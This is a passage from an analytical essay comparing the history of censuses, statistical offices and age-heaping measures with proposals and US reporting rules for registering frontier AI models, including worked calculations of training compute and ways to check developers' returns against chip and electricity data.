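States usually introduced a census first, then a statistical office, then a yearbook, judging by the share of the 85 states that had introduced each one by a given year. States that held their first census in the eighteenth or early nineteenth century typically took a long time to set up an office. Britain set up a statistical department 31 years after its first census and published its first yearbook 22 years after that. The gaps were much shorter in states that held their first census around 1850 or later.

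Not every state followed the order seen in the shares. Austria published a yearbook a year before it had a central office, and Chile had its office eleven years before its first successful census.

Even if every state had followed the same order, this would not prove that each step depended on the one before. An office is harder to maintain than an occasional census, and a yearbook is harder still, so difficulty alone could explain the observed order. The short gaps among late adopters also suggest that long experience with one step was not a prerequisite for the next, since these states evidently did not need decades of census-taking before they could open an office.

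A proper test would check whether later institutions worked any worse in states that skipped a step. The index can't be used for this because it mostly records whether an institution existed, not how well it worked. For civil registers, two of the histories described earlier are more useful. Sweden's parish registers were good enough to supply a census in 1749, before the country had a statistical office, so a register can work without an earlier census or statistical office. Brazil had both by 1872, but its 1874 register still failed.

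### Rounded ages as a test of quality

People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number. If many do, a census shows too many people aged 30, 40 and 50 and too few aged 31 or 49. Demographers call this age heaping. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, used it to measure how much contact people have with the state. They reasoned that people learn their age from birth certificates and schools, and need to know it to vote, marry or claim a pension.

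They used an index that the demographer Robert Myers published in 1940. If everyone reported their age correctly, about a tenth of all ages should end in each digit from 0 to 9. Deaths make the lower digits slightly more common, because more people are alive at 20 than at 29. Myers corrected for this by counting the last digits ten times, first for ages 20 to 79, then 21 to 80, and so on up to 29 to 88, and adding the counts.

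Suppose that, after this correction, 20 per cent of ages end in 0, 16 per cent end in 5 and 8 per cent end in each of the other eight digits. The differences from 10 per cent are 10 points, 6 points and eight times 2 points, which add up to 32. Each misplaced person is counted twice in this sum, as an extra under one digit and a gap under another, so the index is half the sum, or 16. This means that at least 16 per cent of people have the wrong age in the returns.

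Switzerland scored 0.154 in its 2000 census and France 0.315 in 2006, while Sierra Leone scored 22.071 in 2004. Lee and Zhang compared the index with the share of young children whose births had been registered in 49 countries. The correlation was −0.72, so countries with more rounding tended to have registered a smaller share of births. It was still −0.67 after they removed the part of the index that national income could explain.

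A low age-heaping score is weaker evidence than a high one. If people in their twenties prefer odd numbers and people in their thirties prefer even ones, the two errors partly cancel out. People may also know their ages for reasons that have little to do with the state. *Rethinking age heaping* (A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, 2022) cites Chinese censuses between 1953 and 1982 in which even illiterate villagers gave accurate ages, because they remembered the zodiac animal of their birth year and officials carried a table for converting it.

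Census officials can also create or remove age heaping. A'Hearn and colleagues studied Italy with the simpler Whipple index, which compares the number of reported ages ending in 0 or 5 with the expected number, a fifth of the total. Among 1,000 people aged 23 to 62, about 200 should report such an age, so if 304 do, the index is 304 ÷ 200 × 100 = 152. Italy's index in 1871 was 152 when averaged across age groups and 147 by the plain formula.

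Schooling explains little of the variation in such figures within Italy, although economic historians often read them as a measure of numeracy. In 1871, illiterate women in the northern countryside scored 130, about the same as literate men in southern cities, who scored 129. Provincial scores ranged from 105 to 230, but would have ranged only from 137 to 154 if the provinces had differed only in literacy.

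In the south, age heaping stayed high until 1881 and then fell sharply by 1901, even among people who had left school long before. The likely cause is a change in procedure. In the earlier censuses, town councils compiled the figures without central government funding. Luigi Bodio, the head of the statistical office, complained that some of their age tables were "written from the imagination". In 1901 households gave the month and year of birth, and their individual forms went straight to Rome.

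This weakens age heaping more as a measure of what people know than as a measure of information capacity. A state has poor information whether its clerks invent ages or its citizens don't know their own. But officials can't tell from the index which problem they have, and the remedies are quite different.

### War and taxes

An obvious explanation for why states built information capacity is that they needed money and soldiers. Bodio himself thought Italians who suspected that the census served the tax collector were "not wrong", because the government used population figures to distribute taxes and conscription.

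The states that most needed revenue did not necessarily get figures first, and better figures may have come before higher taxes. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023) argue this in *No taxation without informational foundation*. They found that modern taxation in nineteenth-century Argentina and Chile developed after the statistical office, the regular census and the land register. The early offices had only a handful of staff. Provincial governors collected figures on top of their other work, and the Catholic Church supplied records of births and deaths. Landowners and merchants co-operated partly because the figures helped them plan their investments.

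The two countries are among the earliest and most successful cases of state-building outside Europe and North America, so they may not be typical. Vom Hau and colleagues compared a wider set of states using Lee and Zhang's age scores. They found that states with more accurate censuses also collected more tax between 1980 and 2010, but this is weak evidence of whether accurate censuses or higher tax collection came first a century earlier.

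The sequence also does not rule out a tax motive, since a government may start counting in the hope of revenue that arrives only decades later, or hardly at all. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) argues from the land survey that France began under Napoleon that, in unstable political conditions, the gain in revenue may not extend beyond the local level.

War seems to have harmed information capacity in the short run. It closed the French and Prussian offices, and many countries' scores fell around the Second World War, when governments postponed censuses and stopped publishing yearbooks. But defeat also gave Prussia a reason to reopen its office, so war can both weaken and strengthen information capacity in the same country.

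### Votes, health and inheritance

In their 2020 article, Brambor and colleagues tested whether changes in political regime were associated with changes in information capacity. They found that capacity was higher where suffrage had widened, but not where political competition was greater. They contrast this with earlier research on democracy and taxation, and conclude that different parts of state capacity have different histories.

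The link with suffrage has several possible explanations. Officials need lists of voters, and a government that depends on poorer voters may want figures on schools and disease. The influence could also run the other way, since a state that already has good lists of its inhabitants can extend the vote more easily. The association alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The 2016 paper seems to suggest the opposite, because every state with the maximum score in the nineteenth century was undemocratic. But that comparison used only three institutions and looked at levels, not changes. A monarchy can also give more men the vote without meeting the definition of a democracy.

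The need to apportion House seats by population explains the American census of 1790 very well. It also helps explain why the United States went so long without a permanent census office, because apportionment required no figures between censuses. It explains little about Sweden, which kept its population total secret, or Russia, which put its first statistical office inside the Ministry of Police in 1811.

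Public health gave governments a stronger reason to register deaths than to count the living. But the English lawyers who wanted a general register were seeking safer proof of inheritance, for which they did not need a census.

These differences are a problem for the index, which is based on the assumption that all five institutions reflect a single underlying capacity. If the treasury wanted the census and property lawyers wanted the register, a state could be far ahead in one and far behind in the other for reasons unrelated to its overall capacity.

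### Imitation

Brambor and colleagues think late adopters introduced several institutions at about the same time because they were copying other states. Copying fits the timing after 1850 better than war, votes or health do, because states with very different needs adopted the same set of institutions, but it can't explain Sweden in 1749. Independence may also explain some of the clustering, since a new state has to set up most of its departments at once whether or not it is copying anyone. A government that wants an office mainly to improve its reputation has less reason to pay for careful work.

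### Knowledge that people already had

Emigh, Riley and Ahmed (2016) argue in *Changes in Censuses from Imperialist to Welfare States* that the strongest states did not always take the best censuses. Between 1850 and 1930, the United States had a weaker state than Britain but a more developed census. Italy took an ambitious national census in 1861, the year of its unification, when its government was still weak. Several of the states it replaced had already counted their people by name.

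Emigh and colleagues look for the explanation outside government. People sort one another into groups in daily life, and scholars and lobbyists turn those groups into census questions. The main categories were class in Britain, race in the United States and place of residence in Italy. In their view, a census works best when it uses distinctions its respondents already understand and when many groups outside the government want the results. Sweden's experience with its 1749 tables is consistent with the first condition, since the overlapping classes of social rank gave the clergy the most trouble.

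Literacy matters as well as how people classify one another. Zhang and Lee (2020) argue in *Literacy and State–Society Interactions in Nineteenth-Century France* that being able to read and write the language of the administration made it easier to deal with officials. This is consistent with England, where birth registration rose as more people learned to sign their names.

The comparison covers only three countries, and Emigh and colleagues judge a census partly by how much the public uses and debates it. A census can do well on that test and still miss many people. Italy is a poor example of a weak state succeeding if its census returns were bad, and the age returns from the south were bad for at least twenty years.

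Britain's record may also reflect what its politicians wanted more than what its officials could do. Goenaga (2019), in *State Capacity beyond Executive Power*, points out that a state able to run a census may choose not to. When the House of Lords stopped the census bill in 1753, England already had parish overseers, the kind of official who would carry out the 1801 count.

Existing knowledge explains how a government with little money could succeed, which the other accounts do not. Sweden's unpaid commission could rely on clergy who already kept the lists. However, what people already know is useful to a state only if somebody has a reason to pass it on. Brazil's priests also kept lists, but few sent in any figures, and Loveman's work on the revolt of 1852 adds that people may refuse to give the same facts to an official they distrust.

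## The first proposals and reporting duties for AI, 2021 to 2025

The Swedish state could compile its first census from lists of parishioners that clergymen already kept. The people who knew most about new AI models, by contrast, worked for a handful of companies, and officials usually learned of a model when its developer announced it. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what safety tests their rivals were running.

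### Monitoring without a duty to report

Two years earlier, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) had made a milder proposal. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that governments were repeatedly surprised by technologies, such as facial recognition, that researchers had been working on for more than a decade, and that calling in experts after each surprise was too slow.

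Whittlestone and Clark wanted something close to a statistical office for AI. Its staff would follow scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), count research papers by field and estimate from the papers how much compute each result had taken. They would also test products already on sale. Whittlestone and Clark's example was a 2019 study by NIST, the American standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some groups than for others. They wanted governments to do the central work themselves so that officials would learn to interpret the results. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would pay for measurements that suited their interests, and lawmakers would respond to unpleasant surprises with hurried laws.

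The plan would not have required companies to report anything. According to a footnote, governments would examine what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to company information. That made the plan cheap and hard to object to, but it depended on developers continuing to publish, and an office of this kind could not have found a model that its developer did not disclose.

### Proposals for a register

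Hadfield and her co-authors wanted the law to require developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, to tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The office would keep this information confidential and would not receive the model itself. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

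They expected the register to help separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide. But it would list only the developers who complied. To find the others, officials would need another source of information, as English registrars did when parents failed to register births. The ban on unregistered models might help, since customers could report a seller who had no proof of registration, but it would not expose a developer with no customers.

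McKernon and colleagues, whose proposal for a register of models came up earlier, worked out the details in September 2024. Gillian Hadfield was again one of the authors. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if the model met any of four conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- Its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, the word fragments or other small units into which developers divide data.
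- It used at least 10^12 parameters (essentially its weights) at a time.
- Its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and either its data came mainly from a high-risk field, such as biology, nuclear technology or cyberattacks, or tests had shown that it made dangerous work in that field easier.

They chose the numbers to exclude every model released before 2024 and include the next generation.

Besides facts such as compute and test results, the entry would give the developer's legal name and contact details, an outline of the model's design, its purpose, its security and how the developer monitored it after release. McKernon and colleagues did not require any particular safety test because they thought the existing tests were too immature. They left out the sources of the training data and the location of the hardware. The public could look up only whether a model was registered.

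Many of these rules came from older registers. The idea of model families comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medicines that differ only in dose share an entry. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by about 20 per cent in size, compute or data. Read literally, this would let a developer double its training compute in five steps of 15 per cent without a new full entry, though the twice-yearly update should reveal the increase.

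The older registers are stricter in two ways. American officials inspect laboratories that register dangerous pathogens and check the backgrounds of key staff, whereas the AI register would at first rely largely on what developers reported. The older registers also require earlier registration, before clinical trials for a new drug, before manufacture for a pesticide and from the design stage for a nuclear plant. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before its release, for example if someone stole it. They chose later registration because developers would have more reliable information by then and the government would need a much smaller staff.

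### Executive Order 14110

By then the United States already had a reporting duty that began before a model existed. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023).

The first duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm.

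The second was for anyone who acquired, built or owned a large compute cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power.

Officials could not tell in advance which models would be dangerous, so the order set compute thresholds to apply until the department chose its own. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. A cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, but real training runs are much slower, so a month is more realistic. The cluster reports would therefore show who was able to train a reportable model within weeks, and the company reports would show who planned to train one.

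Congress had passed no law about this, and the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles export controls, already used this power to survey industries about their supply chains and production.

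The choice of law affected what the government could ask. BIS had to justify its questions by the needs of the defence industry. For example, it could say that makers of aircraft and missile launchers use AI and must know whether it is reliable. That reasoning easily supported questions about red-team tests and cybersecurity, but it would have been a poor basis for asking about jobs or consumer fraud.

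### One survey and a plan for quarterly returns

BIS sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that the answers were meant to give officials key information about some of the companies' most sensitive projects.

BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it had collected information through the survey. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. The companies' returns were confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were. BIS had sent the survey only to companies it had "identified" as developing or planning such models, so a company it didn't know about would not have received one.

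In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace this single survey with a regular procedure:

1. Notice. On 15 January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster it was acquiring, including those planned for the next six months.
2. Questions. BIS would send questions about training, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
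3. Corrections. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete return and seven to clarify an answer.
4. Nil returns. A company that had reported once and had nothing new would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The nil returns were sensible because, without them, officials could not tell a company with nothing to report from one that had forgotten to report or was avoiding it. But a company that had never reported would not have to send a nil return.

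The BIS proposal counted training runs, so failed runs and models for internal use would be reportable, which they would not be under McKernon and colleagues' design. It also dropped the condition that a cluster be in one data centre, but raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds. It said that the 10^26 threshold was higher than virtually any model then in use had reached. The first survey must therefore have mostly covered companies' plans.

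### Objections to the quarterly returns

BIS estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each for 15 companies. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called this a vast underestimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a return would involve the teams responsible for computing infrastructure, model testing, demand forecasts and legal advice. The Chamber also called 333 hours the maximum per company, but it is the lowest average the estimate allows, because the same total spread over five companies would be 1,000 hours each.

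The companies were probably right that BIS's estimate of 333 hours was too low, but the burden would be serious only if the estimate were very wrong. Ten times as many hours would be the work of about two full-time employees, and BIS described all the companies concerned as well-resourced technology firms.

None of these business groups asked BIS to drop the rule. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) would have accepted reports every six months. McKernon and colleagues also preferred six months and doubted that quarterly reports would add much information about safety. IAPS, a policy institute, objected in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that even quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough, and recommended extra reports on request.

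A notice every six months seems a reasonable compromise. Each would cover plans for the following six months, leaving no gap. With annual notices, a company could decide on a training run in the seventh month and finish it before officials heard anything. Training runs are also growing so quickly that an annual figure would be badly out of date by the time the next one arrived.

Some objections were about details that BIS could easily have fixed. SIIA pointed out that emailing an encrypted file and then its password gives little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. CCIA wanted a clearer definition of a training run, and both groups asked for a consistent way to calculate compute. SIIA also warned that BIS might collect more information than it could evaluate. The worry was fair, since many early statistical offices had too few staff, but BIS could have addressed it by hiring more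 people or by asking for less information.

Others wanted to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, proposed a register of chips and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies. IAPS also wanted staff and outsiders to be able to report voluntarily. These proposals address the gap left by the nil returns, because officials could learn from an employee or a chip register about a training run that the company had not reported.

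### The case against registers

One objection to any register of AI is that the government may fail to protect the information. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. Stolen returns could help a competitor copy a model or a saboteur find a data centre. McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep the register confidential and leave out the most dangerous facts. Executive Order 14110, however, required reports to include the location of clusters, which makes them easier to inspect but also makes a leak more damaging.

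Confidentiality also has drawbacks. McKernon and colleagues say a private register would be easier to set up partly because it would face less public scrutiny. Sweden's Table Commission, by contrast, had argued that publication would lead to more careful returns. Outsiders cannot notice errors in totals they never see. The Defense Production Act also lets the president release the returns if withholding them would harm national defence. American census officials used similar discretion to release personal records during the First World War.

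Another objection is that registers favour large companies, which can more easily afford the staff to comply. SIIA raised this on behalf of start-ups. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, feared that the rule would hold back open-source AI, which others can download and modify, and asked for adjusted reporting. The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small developers. This was convincing in 2024, but a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. BIS could raise the threshold, as the order allowed, but it would then stop receiving reports on models it had previously thought worth knowing about.

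McKernon and colleagues, by contrast, expect open models to need stricter rules, because a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. A register could at least record which models are open without settling how strictly to regulate them.

Opponents also see registration as the first step to licensing, in which a company needs the government's permission to operate. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, compulsory off switches and limits on access among the measures it would make possible. Hadfield and her co-authors call registration "an important foundational step" towards licences where the public wants them. Hadfield's plan already works somewhat like a licence, because the government could remove a developer from the register for inadequate disclosure, which would make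 it illegal to use the developer's model.

The fear is therefore reasonable, but it is a weak argument against keeping a list. Neither proposal would let an official refuse a complete and honest entry because the model seemed unsafe. A legislature could also introduce licences without a register, and would probably write worse rules if it did not know which models existed. The danger is greater when officials can remove entries at their discretion, so the grounds for removal need to be narrow and removals need to be open to appeal.

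### The revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported. The order had lasted just under fifteen months. BIS had not made its proposed rule final, so the quarterly returns never began. The government had the answers to only one survey, which, like a single census, could not show change over time.

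The legal power survived, because the Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) noted that the full effect of the revocation was still unclear, and that a new order of 23 January directed Trump's advisers to look for actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy. BIS could in principle have sent out another survey, but the president was no longer directing it to do so.

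An executive order could take effect quickly. BIS sent its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, whereas civil registration in England began almost a year after Parliament passed the Act. Hadfield and her co-authors had suggested using existing powers in this way while waiting for legislation. But a register improves slowly, as England's did, and a company is unlikely to build a careful reporting system, or an agency to train specialists, for a duty that may disappear after the next election.

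Brazil's register of 1852 had the same weakness, since the government created it by one decree and suspended it by another. A statute on AI reporting would have been harder to undo, because Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. It could also have given BIS a budget for the work and allowed questions beyond national defence. But it would not have guaranteed a good register, as Brazil found after its law of 1870.

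The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, but describes its oversight of advanced models as voluntary. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protection for employees who speak out. It warns that otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

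## Measuring training compute and checking a developer's return

A developer has to calculate a training run's compute to know whether it must report the run. In 2024, companies asked BIS for a consistent way to do this. Engineers use two methods, which give similar but not identical answers.

### Two formulas

The first method counts the arithmetic. A language model reads its training data as tokens, and for each token every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token:

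training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the data twice, every token counts twice. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. Epoch AI prefers this method when the developer has published enough detail, according to *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its database.

The second method starts from the hardware:

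training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. The developer can measure its utilisation, but an outsider usually has to guess.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

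Meta published enough about its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters. The technical notes *Llama 3.1* give 15.6 trillion training tokens and add that Meta chose not to use a mixture of experts, so every parameter counts:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the second method, Meta used 2,048 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, or 16,384 chips. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Accounts of the run often give its length as 54 days, and Meta reported utilisation of about 40 per cent:

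16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (54 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a fifth lower than the first answer, probably because the number of days is too low. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips, so 54 days can't have been the whole run. With the card's chip-hours, the second method gives 4.4 × 10^25, about a sixth higher than the first answer. The card's hours presumably include interruptions and later stages of training, when the chips did less useful work. The two methods agree if average utilisation was about 35 per cent.

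All three answers fall between 10^25 and 10^26, so the choice between them doesn't affect Meta's legal position. A mistake over units could matter more. The same chip has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and using that figure for Llama would double the result. Some sources also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

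Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but they do not think the exact details are critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. An error of a factor of two equals six months of growth at that rate. That is tolerable in a chart of the industry, but for a developer close to the threshold it determines whether a return is due, so the form should specify the method.

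### What belongs in the total

The Llama calculation mostly covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples. They may also use synthetic data, which another model has written, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced good answers.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Customers also fine-tune models repeatedly, and recalculating the total each time would be impractical. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act, an explanatory passage, instead counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

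Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If work that adds 1 per cent to the compute can have the effect of a fivefold increase, the total is a poor guide to the model's abilities, even when it includes that 1 per cent, as the European rule requires.

Reinforcement learning can use much more compute. Writing an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another 6. If a model writes ten attempts of equal length and learns from only one, it uses about 26 operations per parameter for each token learned from, but a developer that counted only the learning would report 6. Heim and Koessler's percentages date from before developers used much compute for this stage and are probably too low now.

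The largest differences come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. Suppose a model like Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them.

| What the developer counts | Total for the small model |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| The same, plus writing the text | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
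| The same, plus training the large model | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The highest total is about 800 times the lowest. Recital 111 clearly counts the compute used to generate the text, but it is less clear about the compute used to train the large model. If that training counts, the small model passes the European threshold of 10^25 operations, even though it may be far weaker than the large model. If it doesn't, the small model may have most of the large model's knowledge of a dangerous subject and still not need registering.

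These totals exclude the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their answers. For that reason, Epoch AI did not try to estimate o1's training compute from its test scores. A threshold for training compute can't account for this extra work either.

### For and against thresholds

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is nevertheless the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider could confirm it without learning how the model works. It also tends to rise with capability, and because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies. They would require developers above the threshold to notify the government and test their models, and would use the test results to decide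 which safeguards were needed.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker is the main critic Heim and Koessler answer. By their account, her 2024 paper questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks what thresholds are for. But they concede that compute is a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute a given capability requires.

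Hooker was right that thresholds go out of date quickly. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described 10^26 as above the frontier and 10^25 as at it. xAI had released Grok-3 a month earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The paper also gives thresholds in operations per second, which shows that even specialists can confuse a chip's speed with the total number of operations in a training run.

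There is also some evidence against a close link between compute and capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet people did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked the other companies' improved algorithms. But a comparison of three models from roughly the same generation can't refute a relationship that holds over many orders of magnitude.

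It is not obvious whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips, which let smaller companies reach it, are a reason to raise it, and so is evidence that the models it covers are harmless. Heim and Koessler list these considerations without settling on a direction.

For a register, the arguments for a compute threshold are stronger than Hooker's objections, because reporting a model that turns out to be harmless is a small burden. The objections have more force against laws that impose expensive safeguards based on compute alone.

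### How many models are above the thresholds

The list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP mentioned earlier dates from about mid-2025. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

For many of the others, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores. It plotted scores against compute for models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched another model's scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-v2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

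Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 had a central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may not have crossed the threshold.

Epoch AI gives most entries in its database one of three confidence ratings, each with a range meant to include the true value nine times in ten. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. A "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 could therefore mean anything from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, a range that includes both thresholds. Researchers can still use such estimates to study trends, because errors for individual models partly cancel out, but an official could hardly use a single estimate to justify fining a company.

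Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and 235 by 2030 (61 and 528). These totals cover notable, publicly announced models and count all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, so a register that listed each version would be longer.

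There is less evidence from 2026. In the middle of the year, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, which was barely bigger than Grok 3's in February 2025. Developers may have stopped making pre-training runs much larger, or they may have stopped publishing the details outsiders need to estimate their size. Unlike a public list, a compulsory return could show which explanation is right.

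Governments could keep the register short by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run. Epoch AI's central projection has only 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56. But a developer would need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor might keep secret. The government would have to collect that figure and announce a new threshold regularly.

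### Chip sales and electricity

An official who has a developer's return doesn't need to estimate everything from scratch. Outside records can confirm the figures for a reported run or reveal an unreported one, though most are better at confirming figures.

Chip sales look promising because so few companies make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Outside researchers already estimate sales. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed with Google, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s.

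A chip's buyer is often not its user, since some developers rent most of their chips. At the end of 2025 five large technology companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the total that year. Chips can also change hands after the first sale. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip an identity number, recording every transfer and auditing a random sample.

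Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tries to get from owners to users. It combines developers' statements about their electricity capacity with financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. The results for December 2025 are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
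|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are proportionally the widest because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products. The top of SpaceXAI's range is only 27 per cent above the bottom.

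Even an exact count of a developer's chips would not reveal an unreported run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.74 million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours, and a tenth of them could do it in 17 days. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and Epoch AI has found that final training runs account for a small fraction of what developers spend on research compute. A reportable run could easily go unnoticed among this other work. The estimate is more useful for catching an impossible return, such as one that reports a larger run than the developer's chips could have completed.

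Electricity use has a similar limit. Epoch AI estimates a training cluster's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the power of each, then allowing for the rest of the server and for cooling. For 16,384 H100s at 700 watts each, the estimate is about 23 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Meta found that when thousands of chips pause or restart together, demand can suddenly fall or rise by tens of megawatts. These swings might help distinguish training a model from serving it to customers, though they would not give the total compute.

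To estimate compute from power, an official must also know which chips are using the power. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its electrical capacity roughly tripled each year, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The capacity figures also come from OpenAI itself, so checking its return against them would be a little like checking an American birth register against a list the postmaster had copied from the registrar.

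### Satellite images and cloud customers

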